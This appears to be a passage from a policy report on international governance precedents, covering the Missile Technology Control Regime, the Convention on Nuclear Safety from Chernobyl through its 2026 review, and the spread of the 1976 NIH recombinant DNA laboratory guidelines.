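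Space rockets were the other main difficulty. According to Bowen, the United States took about 18 months to persuade all the allies that missile controls would not work unless they also covered space launchers. Doing so would require the allies to extend their controls from weapons to dual-use goods, and it risked damaging relations with developing countries and disrupting joint space projects. The European Space Agency's rockets were a particular worry, because factories in several countries made the parts and shipped them across Europe for assembly.

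The seven governments also wanted to prevent any member from gaining a commercial advantage over the others, which a common list of goods and common licensing rules would do. The logic is the same as in level-playing-field pressure, but security officials took the initiative, not exporters who wanted their rivals bound by the same rules.

The seven governments reached a consensus in March 1985 and began applying the restrictions before announcing them. France then held up the announcement by demanding American concessions over the Treaty of Rarotonga, which created a nuclear-free zone in the South Pacific, where France tested its nuclear weapons. The governments exchanged diplomatic notes on 16 April 1987.

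The announcement's fact sheet, in the U.S. government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987), presents the guidelines as a decision about how the United States would handle its own exports. The other governments adopted identical guidelines under their own laws, and France, Italy and West Germany did not issue a formal statement. No legislature had to ratify the guidelines, so the domestic bargaining in Putnam's two-level game took place mostly between government departments.

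This kind of arrangement is called a supplier regime. Exporting countries agree on a list of goods and on how to treat applications to export them, but each one issues or refuses its own licences. Similar groups cover nuclear goods (the Nuclear Suppliers Group), conventional arms (the Wassenaar Arrangement) and materials for chemical and biological weapons (the Australia Group). The Australia Group chair's statement (2026) describes 42 countries and the European Union harmonizing their controls while keeping sovereign control over licensing.

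Supplier regimes are easier to create than treaties, but they give members fewer ways to hold one another to their promises. Vann Van Diepen, who led American work on the MTCR from 1991 to 2006, argues in a foreword to Speier's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995) that new arms control arrangements are much more likely to be non-binding regimes of this kind than formal treaties.

### The two categories

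The MTCR's list of controlled goods has two categories.

**Category I** covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with their main subsystems, such as stages, engines and guidance sets. Members apply a "strong presumption" against exporting these items and may export them only on rare occasions. They may not export production facilities for them.

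**Category II** mostly covers dual-use goods such as propellants, structural materials and navigation instruments. Members decide case by case whether to export them. They later added complete rockets and drones that can fly at least 300 km but cannot carry the Category I payload.

The negotiators took 500 kg as roughly the weight of the lightest nuclear warhead that an inexperienced country could build, and 300 km as the distance that mattered in the most compact conflict regions, mainly the Middle East. Ozga cites a Canadian government paper that gives a more practical reason for the range limit, which is that governments could agree on it and build export controls around it.

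The thresholds apply to what a rocket can do, whatever its maker advertises. A rocket flies further with a lighter payload, so officials have to work out its range with a 500 kg payload. For the three invented rockets below, suppose for simplicity that every extra 100 kg of payload reduces range by 20 km.

| Rocket | Advertised performance | Range with 500 kg | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 kg to 250 km | 310 km | I |
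| B | 600 kg to 270 km | 290 km | II |
| C | 300 kg to 400 km | 360 km | I |

Neither Rocket A nor Rocket C meets both thresholds at its advertised payload and range, but each can carry 500 kg farther than 300 km. Rocket B can reach 300 km only if its payload is cut to 450 kg, so it falls into Category II under the later rules.

The United States and China disagreed over whether the regime's limits applied to the M-11, a Chinese missile with a stated range of 280 km. American officials said that with a smaller warhead it could fly more than 300 km and still carry over 500 kg. Chinese leaders disputed this, but in 1994 China accepted that a missile's inherent capability determines whether the limits apply.

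Piloted aircraft can also deliver nuclear weapons, but the regime does not cover them. When the regime began, an American official said that missiles offered greater speed and surprise, and that similar controls were not feasible for an aircraft market worth tens of billions of dollars a year. China, which exported missiles, later called the exclusion of aircraft a double standard because the United States and its allies exported fighter planes.

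### Were the rules "virtually identical" to American ones?

Ozga, relying on a 1989 study by Aaron Karp, writes that the MTCR's restrictions were "virtually identical" to earlier American ones. On her account, the United States turned its own missile policy into an international one.

For goods, American controls largely came before the MTCR. The main components that NSDD-70 listed in 1982 are also on the MTCR's list, and both the directive and the regime treat missile technology more strictly than dual-use goods. GAO reported in 1988 that Commerce was imposing new licence requirements only on certain technical data, because it already controlled the dual-use goods for national security reasons.

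The American policy, NSDD-70, was a template for the regime, but it lacked the regime's numerical thresholds, and the United States had to change its own rules to carry out what it had negotiated. NSDD-70 does not mention 500 kg or 300 km. It covers missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead "a significant distance", a standard that would be hard to apply consistently across seven licensing systems. The Commerce Department's existing controls gave it little power over missile-related sales outside the Soviet bloc. It gained the authority to refuse those sales on missile grounds only through regulations issued in April 1987 as part of the new arrangement.

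Some of the template may not have been purely American either. The former State Department official who wrote *MTCR* wanted to start from COCOM's list because allied licensing offices already knew its legal language. If the negotiators used that list, they were partly copying text the allies had helped write.

The American initiative was probably necessary for an agreement in 1987. The allies had doubts about controlling space rockets, and several of them enforced the rules poorly afterwards, so they are unlikely to have started such talks themselves. The foreign rocket programmes of 1978 to 1981 explain the timing better than the older American controls, which had existed for years without producing negotiations.

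### Gaps in the regime

The seven founders left out China and the Soviet Union, the dominant exporter of complete missiles. American officials said it was simpler to begin with close allies and invite others later. Bowen thinks a more likely reason is that they expected Moscow to be uninterested or hostile, because it gained money and influence from missile sales. In March 1988 it emerged that China had sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of 2,700 km. China and the Soviet Union both saw the regime as directed against them.

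Members also failed to control their own companies. The best-known case is the Condor II, an Argentine rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 km. Argentina said it was for launching satellites, but American intelligence concluded in 1988 that the ultimate aim was to supply Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each. Firms from several western European countries, including MTCR members, were providing technology for the project.

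The regime had no inspectors or penalties to deal with this, so the United States blocked sales of American technology to SNIA-BPD, an Italian company that was supplying the Condor II. Sales resumed in April 1988, after Italy had addressed American concerns. In 1989 Italian authorities charged nine former employees of the company with illegal exports.

American agencies also had problems. GAO found in 1990 that a Pentagon official had spent nearly two years trying to get Commerce to control mixers for rocket propellant. The State Department had given Commerce about 600 names linked to missile concerns, but Commerce had put only about 100 into its screening system. Its officials first blamed the computer's limited capacity and later said the other names did not justify the extra work. Commerce had also denied three licences without telling the State Department, so other members of the regime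 did not know to refuse the same buyers.

The auditors found no approvals of MTCR-controlled goods for Iraq after the regime began. But Commerce approved 16 of 20 applications to supply an Iraqi research centre linked to missile development. The approved applications either covered goods outside the MTCR list or predated the regime. Commerce later suspended two of these licences. A broader study by the Wisconsin Project, an arms control research group, examined 771 licences for dual-use exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990, worth $1.5 billion in total. American intelligence knew that some of the buyers were involved in Iraq's weapons programmes.

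The Iraqi sales showed that no list could include everything useful for building a missile. In December 1990 the United States adopted a catch-all control, which required a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knew, or the government had told it, that the item might go to a missile project of concern. The Commerce Department had opposed this at first because foreign competitors would not face the same rule. After the 1991 Gulf War, the American government urged other MTCR members to adopt similar controls, and the regime's guidelines now require them. The catch-all control is a clearer case of a national rule spreading than the original list, because the United States had it in force before asking others to adopt it.

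### The 1990 sanctions law and the new members

The Condor II also led Congress to conclude that the regime needed penalties. In November 1990 Congress passed a law requiring sanctions on American and foreign companies that took part in missile trade prohibited by the MTCR. The Bush administration opposed the law because it wanted to weigh missile sales against other interests. Senator Richard Lugar asked whether allies would still share information about their own companies if doing so could lead to American sanctions.

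Congress exempted exports that another member's government had authorized, unless the exporter had obtained the approval by fraud. This made membership more valuable, since only member governments could protect their exporters from American sanctions. By early 1994 the United States had used the law six times.

Sanctions were also useful in bargaining:

- Israel agreed to follow the guidelines after the United States threatened sanctions and the loss of defence business.
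- China gave a written promise to follow them in 1992, partly in return for an end to sanctions over M-11 technology sent to Pakistan.
- Russia had agreed to sell India rocket engines and the technology to make them. The United States imposed sanctions and made Russia's entry into the commercial satellite launch market depend on changing the deal. In 1993 Russia promised to deliver only the engines, although it reportedly went on transferring some of the technology.

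The United States used access to its market to press countries to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, which had no legal force of its own. This pressure was better at obtaining promises than at getting countries to keep them. Bowen describes a recurring gap between what China promised and what its arms exporters did.

By January 1993 the regime had grown from 7 members to 22, all of them fairly like-minded democracies. To encourage other countries to join, the Clinton administration then offered to let new members keep their civilian space rockets and become eligible to buy launch technology from existing members. Argentina, Brazil, Russia and South Africa, all former targets of the regime, joined between 1993 and 1995. Critics said the MTCR was becoming a "missile supermarket". The new members also gained a veto over changes to the regime's rules, which require consensus.

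### Did it slow missile programmes?

Argentina announced the end of the Condor II missile in 1990, which Bowen attributes largely to the embargo by MTCR members and American pressure. In 1988 the Brazilian Air Force said that the regime's restrictions would prevent it from building its satellite launcher before 1992. The Air Force had an obvious reason to blame foreigners for the delay, but Bowen also finds that the embargo nearly halted work on the launcher. He concludes that the regime slowed missile proliferation dramatically by making it more expensive.

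These programmes faced obstacles besides the embargo. South Africa gave up its launcher partly because it would not have been commercially viable, and American officials used a RAND Corporation study of the "miserable" economics of Brazil's rocket to discourage other countries. India and Israel had started early enough to develop much of the embargoed technology themselves. North Korea kept selling Scud missiles to Iran and Syria despite American sanctions.

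The burden was also uneven. In the regime's first 29 months, the United States reported 29 licence denials, while the other members together reported 13. This fits what happened with the Condor II, but it does not prove that the other members were lax, because nobody knows how many applications they received.

It seems safer to accept Ozga's more modest conclusion that the regime delays a determined government but cannot stop it by itself. The delay also gets shorter as more countries outside the regime learn to make the key parts.

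The MTCR has not led to a treaty. In 1995 its members rejected proposals for a global ban on ballistic missiles of certain ranges. According to Smith's *Rules for the Road?* (2002), their debates did produce a code of conduct on ballistic missiles, and more than 80 states had reportedly agreed on a draft by early 2002. The code now has 145 subscribing countries. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) notes that the code encourages early notice of launches but sets no clear deadline.

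### The United States loosens its own rule

The 1987 thresholds also cover large drones, which few countries made at the time. The presumption against exporting them later became a problem for American manufacturers. Ford (2020), then a senior State Department official, argues in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that the rule treated slow surveillance drones like nuclear-capable missiles and let less careful sellers such as China take over the market for them.

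In March 2018 the United States proposed treating drones with a maximum speed below 800 km per hour as Category II items. After more than two years of talks, not every member had agreed, and in July 2020 the United States adopted the change as national policy. Ford's legal argument was that a presumption of denial is not a prohibition and can be overcome. That is true of a single export, but overcoming the presumption in advance for a whole class of drones comes close to rewriting a rule that the members had not all agreed to change.

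The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy, and the second Trump administration loosened export controls further in September 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the State Department now reviews drone exports much as it reviews exports of piloted fighter aircraft, which the MTCR has never covered. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that this would open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones.

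The stated reasons were largely commercial. Kuramitsu (2025) reports in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* that an American official told Reuters the country would become "the premier drone provider" instead of leaving that position to Turkey and China. Competition had once given the United States a reason to seek common rules with its allies, but it became a reason to relax American restrictions when the United States could not hold foreign drone makers to the same restraint.

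The non-binding form that made the MTCR possible in 1987 also made this easy, because the United States did not have to amend or leave a treaty. The United States still describes the regime as an important part of its security policy. In 2018 Van Diepen warned that weaker controls on drones could be used to justify weaker controls on conventionally armed missiles.

China, which has never joined the MTCR, also sets its own rules for drone exports. Chen (2026) reports in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* that a revision announced in October 2026 tightened controls on some higher-risk items and simplified exports of products now common in civilian use.

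## Nuclear safety: national regulators, Chernobyl and the conventions

By 1986, governments had been licensing and inspecting nuclear power stations for about three decades, under much stricter rules than they applied to CFCs or missile parts. No treaty covered the safety of these stations. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Governments agreed on two narrow treaties within five months, but the broader Convention on Nuclear Safety took eight years.

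### Licences, inspections and the power to stop a reactor

Nuclear safety law works mainly through licences. Nobody may build or run a reactor without one. The regulator can attach conditions, send inspectors to check that the operator meets them, and suspend or withdraw the licence if it doesn't.

In 1954, the United States Congress let private companies own nuclear reactors and put the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of licensing them. A company needed a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to run it. But the AEC also had to promote nuclear power, so it was regulating an industry it was trying to expand. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, and licensing passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began work in January 1975 with no duty to promote nuclear power. In March 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down because engineers had used a faulty method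 to calculate whether the reactors' pipes would survive an earthquake.

In 1957, a fire in a reactor at Windscale in Britain spread radioactive iodine over nearby farms. Parliament passed a licensing law two years later, and the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate enforced it. American officials wrote detailed technical rules, while the British inspectorate set broad conditions and left each operator to show that its plant was safe.

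### Three decades without a safety treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, could recommend safety standards but could seldom impose them. Washington (1997), in *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime*, explains that the agency's standards were mandatory only for its own operations and for projects it assisted. Rules from 1960 allowed it to send safety inspectors to some of these projects, but it never made an uninvited inspection, and in 1976 it replaced the word "inspections" with "safety missions". From 1974 it also wrote voluntary codes of practice on siting, design, operation, quality assurance and the organization of national regulators.

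The IAEA had much more power over nuclear weapons risks than over safety. Under safeguards agreements, its inspectors visited plants to check that nobody was diverting nuclear material to bombs. Governments accepted these visits because they saw the spread of nuclear weapons as an international danger, whereas they saw an accident as mainly the problem of the country where it happened. Proposals for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA could refer to either its safeguards role or its safety role.

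Governments also regarded the balance between safety and cost as their own decision. Remote sites and containment buildings could multiply the capital cost of a plant. The Soviet Union, which was more worried about its energy supply, built a type of reactor at Chernobyl that no western country would have licensed. Critics in countries with strict rules feared instead that governments could agree only on a weak common standard, which might then undermine the stronger national ones.

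Differences in reactor design made common rules harder to write. An older plant might fail a newer standard, but its operator could often compensate by running the plant differently, so regulators preferred to judge each shortfall individually. Washington adds that it is hard to prove one country's approach safer than another's.

Nuclear operators had little commercial reason to want foreign plants under the same safety rules, unlike American exporters, who wanted their foreign competitors bound by the same bribery rules. A power station sells most of its electricity at home, where it competes with coal and gas, so a French utility did not lose customers when Soviet reactors were cheaper to build.

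The accident at Three Mile Island did not change this. In March 1979, two weeks after the NRC's shutdown order, a reactor at the Pennsylvania plant partly melted. West Germany, Sweden and Brazil asked the IAEA to do more about safety, and the agency set up a system for reporting incidents. In 1982 it started a programme in which teams of experts reviewed plants, but only by invitation. It also published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on sharing information about accidents in 1985, but governments were not ready to make either set binding.

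### The two conventions of 1986

The Soviet government said nothing in public about the Chernobyl explosion for two days, by which time a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Radioactive material spread across much of Europe. In May 1986 the IAEA's board asked government experts to draft two treaties on the same subjects as the guidelines of 1984 and 1985. Fifty-one countries signed them in September, within hours of their approval.

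The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when radioactive material may cross a border and affect safety in another state. The state where the accident happened must immediately tell the states at risk, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. That state does not have to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Under the companion convention on assistance, a state that receives a request for help must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms.

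Neither treaty regulates reactors, and both require little of governments unless an accident happens, which helps to explain how quickly they were agreed. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1998), the first request under the assistance convention came from Brazil in 1987, after a radiological accident in Goiânia. By 1998 no state had formally invoked the notification convention.

### From Chernobyl to a treaty on reactors

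Five years after Chernobyl, there was still no international agreement on the safety of the reactors themselves. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991) noted that every international safety standard was voluntary. Some governments wanted to make standards mandatory, but others, including the United States, thought this would infringe national sovereignty.

Chernobyl, however, had given operators a reason to care about foreign plants. The Netherlands dropped plans for two reactors, and Austria, Denmark and Ireland renounced nuclear power. Washington writes that many in the industry expected public opposition to stifle growth until governments could convincingly assure people that nuclear power was safe, and that operators became less hostile to outside regulation. Western operators had little to fear from a badly run foreign plant's low costs, but an accident there could turn their own customers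 and governments against nuclear power.

The end of the Cold War also increased contact between western governments and countries with Soviet-designed reactors. In 1990 the member states of the European Community proposed an international conference on nuclear safety. The conference met in Vienna in September 1991, where Klaus Töpfer, the German environment minister, suggested a convention. The IAEA's member states asked for an outline the same month. According to *International convention on nuclear safety*, by Jankowitsch and Flakus, experts then met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994, with as many as 123 people from 53 countries at one meeting.

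Odette Jankowitsch, who was secretary to this group, describes two camps in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 54* (1994). The first, mainly European countries with few or no nuclear plants, wanted a framework convention covering the whole industry, including waste, with detailed standards in annexes or protocols. Some of them also wanted compulsory international control. The second camp, which included countries with large nuclear programmes, preferred a single treaty limited to broad principles for working power plants.

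The second camp won. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1993) found that most of the national representatives it consulted opposed enforcement by the IAEA or any similar body. Most also wanted the treaty to cover more than civil power plants. The treaty covered only those plants, but the representatives got a promise of a separate one on radioactive waste, which governments adopted in 1997.

The dispute over standards continued at the final conference in June 1994. The records in the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) show who was on each side:

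- The United States objected that detailed technical provisions would intrude on governments' responsibility to regulate their own industries.
- Brazil wanted the treaty to encourage a culture of safety "without mandatory or punitive measures", and pointed out that some safety improvements were extremely expensive.
- Austria would have preferred compulsory minimum technical standards, with the IAEA as a regulator.
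- Turkey, which had no nuclear plants but worried about those in neighbouring countries, wanted any plant that its owners could not upgrade to close immediately.
- Nigeria asked for work to begin soon on adding specific standards.

Switzerland wanted a broader treaty too, but it preferred an imperfect convention to none. The conference adopted the text on 17 June 1994 without a vote. It took effect on 24 October 1996, after 22 states had ratified it, including 17 with reactors.

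### What the convention requires

The convention applies to civil nuclear power plants on land. Its main articles set duties for governments and leave the technical details to them.

| Article | What each party must do | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Review existing plants, make reasonably practicable improvements, and plan to close plants that it cannot bring up to standard | How soon to close them, considering energy needs and economic effects |
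| 7 | Maintain a system of safety rules, licences, inspections and enforcement | The content of the rules |
| 8 | Give a regulator enough authority, staff and money, and effectively separate it from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy | How to organize the separation |
| 9 | Make the licence holder primarily responsible for safety | How to hold it to this |
| 15 | Keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable and below fixed limits | The limits |
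| 5 and 20 | Report on how it has carried out each duty, and discuss the reports with other parties | How candid to be |

Article 6 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety was the most important article for eastern Europe, where many reactors fell short of western standards. Its clause on the timing of shutdowns made it easier for those countries to join, but also let a government short of electricity keep an unsafe plant open for years without clearly breaking the treaty.

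This is an incentive convention, a treaty that relies on national reports and review by other parties instead of inspection or penalties. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organization that works on nuclear risks, lists no verification provisions for it. If parties disagree about what the treaty means, they consult at a meeting.

The drafters had two arguments for this design. Jankowitsch reports that the experts did not want to weaken the principle that each state is responsible for its own plants. They believed that a government's own interest in avoiding accidents, backed by pressure from its peers, would work better than outside control. The IAEA Bulletin adds that fixed standards might have caused "stagnation", because they could have gone out of date while the treaty stayed the same.

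The first argument is weak for the governments that matter most. A government that understood its own interest in avoiding accidents would need little outside pressure, while one that put electricity first, as the Soviet Union had, might resist it. But the United States would probably not have joined a treaty with inspectors, and perhaps neither would the countries whose reactors caused the most concern. GAO reported in 1993 that negotiators had chosen the incentive form partly to attract countries with Soviet-designed reactors that lacked basic safety features.

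### How much came from national law?

The convention's content came largely, though indirectly, from national practice. Regulators' rules and experience went into the IAEA's voluntary codes. The agency's advisers then condensed the codes into a short document of basic principles, *The Safety of Nuclear Installations*, which the negotiators used as their main technical source. According to Jankowitsch, the document was written from the viewpoint of a national regulator, so a group of lawyers and engineers had to turn its principles into duties for states.

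Staff of national regulators also did much of the negotiating. The chairman of the expert group worked for Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board. The American vice-president of the final conference was Carlton Stoiber, who ran the NRC's international office. In *Status of the International Nuclear Safety Convention (INSC)* (Stoiber, 1994), he assured the NRC's commissioners that the draft was consistent with the IAEA's existing safety work.

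The Missile Technology Control Regime was modelled on American export policy, but the Convention on Nuclear Safety was not modelled on any single country's law. Article 8, which requires regulation to be separated from the promotion of nuclear energy, resembles the American reform of 1974, but the negotiating records do not show that it came from any one country. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the conference that norms growing into law caused fewer problems than "the creation of instant law".

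This origin made the treaty easy to comply with for countries with established regulators. The U.S. Congress' *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, the document that sent the treaty to the Senate, says the United States needed no new legislation to comply. In Putnam's terms, the treaty was well inside the American win-set. Even so, the United States did not ratify it until 1999, so a legislature can take a long time to turn to a treaty even when compliance is easy.

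National law does not explain the timing of the treaties. The best evidence comes from Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, because the same national rules and voluntary codes existed before both accidents. Three Mile Island had no serious effects abroad and led to more voluntary cooperation, whereas Chernobyl contaminated other countries and led to two treaties in five months, which makes it a trigger event for them in the strict sense.

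Chernobyl's connection with the 1994 convention is looser. Blix said the two accidents had created the political will for the convention, but Jankowitsch traces it to the European proposal of 1990 and a wish to prevent accidents instead of responding to them. Chernobyl and the political changes after 1989 were probably both necessary. The accident gave western governments more reason to fear Soviet-designed reactors, and the political changes gave them a better chance of getting the countries that ran those reactors to accept a treaty. Because of decades of national regulation, governments already agreed on most of what a treaty would contain by the time they wanted one.

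### How peer review works

The parties review one another's reports about every three years. The latest review, which ended in April 2026, had these steps:

1. Each party had to submit a national report by 1 September 2025.
2. The other parties read the reports and sent written questions by 15 December.
3. The reporting party had until 16 March 2026 to answer.
4. In April the parties met in Vienna and split into seven groups, each mixing countries with large, small and no nuclear programmes. Each country presented its report to its group and answered more questions.
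5. The group agreed by consensus on a review of that country, listing good practices, challenges and suggestions.

The debates are confidential. The reviewers do not visit plants, and the people who write a report usually have a stake in it. NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), for example, was written jointly by the American regulator and an organization of nuclear operators.

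At the convention's second review meeting, in 2002, the parties concluded that regulators had become more independent and better funded since the first one in 1999, and that many countries had improved older plants. The parties were assessing themselves, and in eastern Europe it is hard to separate the convention's effects from those of western aid and the European Union's entry conditions. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria agreed to close Soviet-designed reactors in order to join the EU. This was a form of market-access pressure, and it was much stronger than critical questions from other countries at a review meeting. In 2009 the EU also made the convention's obligations mandatory for its members under EU law.

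### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan had been a party to the convention since it took effect. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Congress had tried to end this kind of conflict of interest by abolishing the AEC, and Article 8 of the convention addresses it.

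A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the nuclear regulator had not been independent of the ministry or the power companies. The regulator had known since 2006 that a large enough tsunami could cut off all power at the Fukushima plant, but it had not made the owner fix the problem. Peer review had not forced Japan to make the regulator independent. Because Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety does not define "effective separation", a government could regulate and promote nuclear power from the same ministry and still claim to comply. Japan replaced the agency with a more independent regulator in 2012, after the accident.

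The parties began their fifth review on 4 April 2011, less than four weeks after the tsunami. They expressed condolences to Japan and promised to check their own plants. According to NTI, the country groups found "a high degree of compliance" with the convention. That may well have been true of most parties, but Japan could comply on paper, so compliance was a poor test of whether its plants were safe.

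### The Swiss proposal and the Vienna Declaration

Switzerland, which had settled for an imperfect treaty in 1994, later proposed to strengthen it. Its amendment would have required countries to design new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to limit long-term contamination outside the plant. It would also have required them to use this aim as a guide when upgrading existing plants. The second requirement could have been the more expensive one, because owners would have had to modify reactors built decades earlier.

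Amending the convention is difficult. If the parties cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of them (about 65 at today's membership) must adopt the amendment at a special conference. It takes effect only after three-quarters (more than 70) have ratified it, and it binds only the parties that have ratified it.

The parties called a conference for 9 February 2015 but did not reach consensus on the amendment. The United States was among its opponents. American officials argued that ratification would take years and leave countries under different obligations. Instead, the parties unanimously adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. It keeps the Swiss aim for new plants. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable".

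The declaration gave reviewers a clearer standard to ask about but no new power. Chernobyl led governments to turn voluntary guidelines into law within months, but Fukushima did not have the same effect. One likely reason is that the 1986 conventions required governments only to share information and consider requests for help, whereas the Swiss amendment could have required costly work on their own reactors.

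### Membership and the 2026 review

The convention's 98 parties are 97 states and Euratom, the European nuclear organization. Iran, which started its first power reactor in 2011, is not on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's list of parties.

Eighty-seven parties attended the tenth review meeting, held in Vienna from 13 to 24 April 2026 (Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, *Summary Report*, 2026). Thirteen submitted no national report and 33 asked no written questions. None of those 13 has a working nuclear plant, so the missing reports mattered less for safety than their number suggests. The parties sent one another 5,481 questions and left only 79 unanswered, but Bangladesh, which is building its first nuclear plant, answered none of the questions it received. The meeting reaffirmed the Vienna Declaration and acknowledged that low participation was limiting the value of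 the reviews.

The war in Ukraine caused a more serious problem. Russian forces occupy the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, and Russia tried to report on it as its own. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) rejected this, saying that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant and that Russia was preventing Ukraine's regulator from doing its job. The summary report says that an unnamed party could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict. It leaves the competing statements about Zaporizhzhia to a separate report by the meeting's president. The parties will meet again in April 2029.

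## Recombinant DNA: laboratory guidelines that spread without a treaty

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines for experiments that move genes between species. By 1980 more than two dozen other countries had set up committees to oversee the same work, and many had copied the American rules or a British alternative. No treaty required this. The European Community tried to make the rules binding on its members but gave up.

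### From a pause to Asilomar

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining segments of DNA from different organisms. They put it into a living cell, often a bacterium, which copies the new genes as it multiplies. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey virus into a gut bacterium, because the virus caused tumours in hamsters. Sheldon Krimsky's history *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) describes how one of Berg's graduate students had grown uneasy about the plan. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks better. About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards matched to the risk. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*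 (Fredrickson 1991) reports that only four or five people voted against the final statement. The next day a committee of the US National Institutes of Health adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### What the 1976 guidelines required

The NIH guidelines replaced the Asilomar statement and were stricter. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists the experiments that they ruled out for the time being:

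- using DNA from organisms that cause serious diseases, or from certain cancer viruses
- deliberately transferring genes for very powerful toxins, such as botulinum toxin
- making plant diseases more virulent or able to attack more species
- giving microbes a drug resistance that they do not acquire naturally, if this could make the drug less useful
- releasing any organism that contains recombinant DNA into the environment
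- growing more than 10 litres of organisms known to make harmful products, unless NIH's advisory committee made an exception

Other experiments could go ahead with the right containment. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory, and NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) describes four levels of it.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
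| P1 | An ordinary laboratory with standard precautions and open benches |
| P2 | Limited access during experiments, and safety cabinets for work that creates a lot of airborne droplets |
| P3 | Separation from public areas, air that flows inward, and safety cabinets for all work with open vessels |
| P4 | A separate building or sealed area where staff change clothes and shower, with treatment of air and waste before they leave |

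Biological containment means working with organisms that are unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Most experiments used K-12, a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that scientists had cultured since the 1920s and that does not usually settle in the human gut. The lowest level, EK1, was ordinary K-12 with gene carriers that were unlikely to spread to other bacteria. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacterium or the carrier, such as by making the bacterium depend on special nutrients, and prove in the laboratory that it could rarely survive elsewhere. EK3 also required tests in animals, including humans or other primates. By January 1977, nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval.

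A researcher who wanted to study one gene from a bird would usually run a "shotgun" experiment, cutting up all of the bird's DNA and inserting the mixed fragments into bacteria. Some fragments might carry an unknown virus or a harmful gene, so the guidelines required fairly strict containment. The requirements became less strict as the researcher learned more about the material.

| What the researcher inserts or grows | Containment required |
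|---|---|
| A mixture of all the bird's DNA | P3 and EK2 |
| One fragment, at least 99% pure and free of harmful genes | P2 and EK2, or P3 and EK1 |
| Bacteria from the shotgun experiment that carry one well-studied fragment with no harmful genes | P2 and EK1 |

The same shotgun experiment with monkey DNA required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Because no EK3 system existed, only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could do it. The guidelines treated primate DNA as more dangerous because it was more likely to contain genes or viruses that could affect people. These dangers were hypothetical, since nobody knew of a case in which recombinant DNA had produced a hazardous organism.

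When researchers applied for a grant, they had to assess the hazard and propose a level of containment. A biohazard committee at their university or institute certified that the facilities there were suitable, and NIH's reviewers then made their own assessment. NIH could end the funding of anyone who broke the rules. The guidelines were not law. They originally bound only research supported by NIH (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but other federal agencies then agreed to impose them on the researchers they funded.

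### How the rules travelled

NIH wanted foreign laboratories to follow the guidelines too. When it announced them, NIH (1976) said it had sent them to the science attachés of foreign embassies in Washington. The head of its recombinant DNA office was leaving that day to brief a World Health Organization committee in Geneva, and would also brief officials in Britain and at the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of scientists.

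Britain was already preparing its own rules. In 1976 a government working party published the Williams report, which proposed a code of practice and a central committee, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG). The American guidelines specified containment in great detail and left much of the supervision to local committees, whereas GMAG reviewed each proposed experiment and advised on its containment. The British code covered both private and public laboratories, and from 1978 the law required all of them to notify the authorities of their work. Singer found the British definitions somewhat stricter at the lower levels of physical containment and the American ones stricter at the top. The Williams report did not prohibit any experiment outright.

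Other governments therefore had two templates to choose from. Russell (1984), in *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, surveyed 32 countries and found many combinations of the two.

| Country | Rules in use by about 1980 | How the country enforced them |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | American | Through research funding; industry complied voluntarily |
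| Denmark | British | Partly through research funding |
| Australia | British for physical containment, American for biological containment | Voluntarily, with some support from funding agencies |
| Hungary | American | By law |
| Soviet Union | Its own, drawing on both | By law; inspectors could stop the work |

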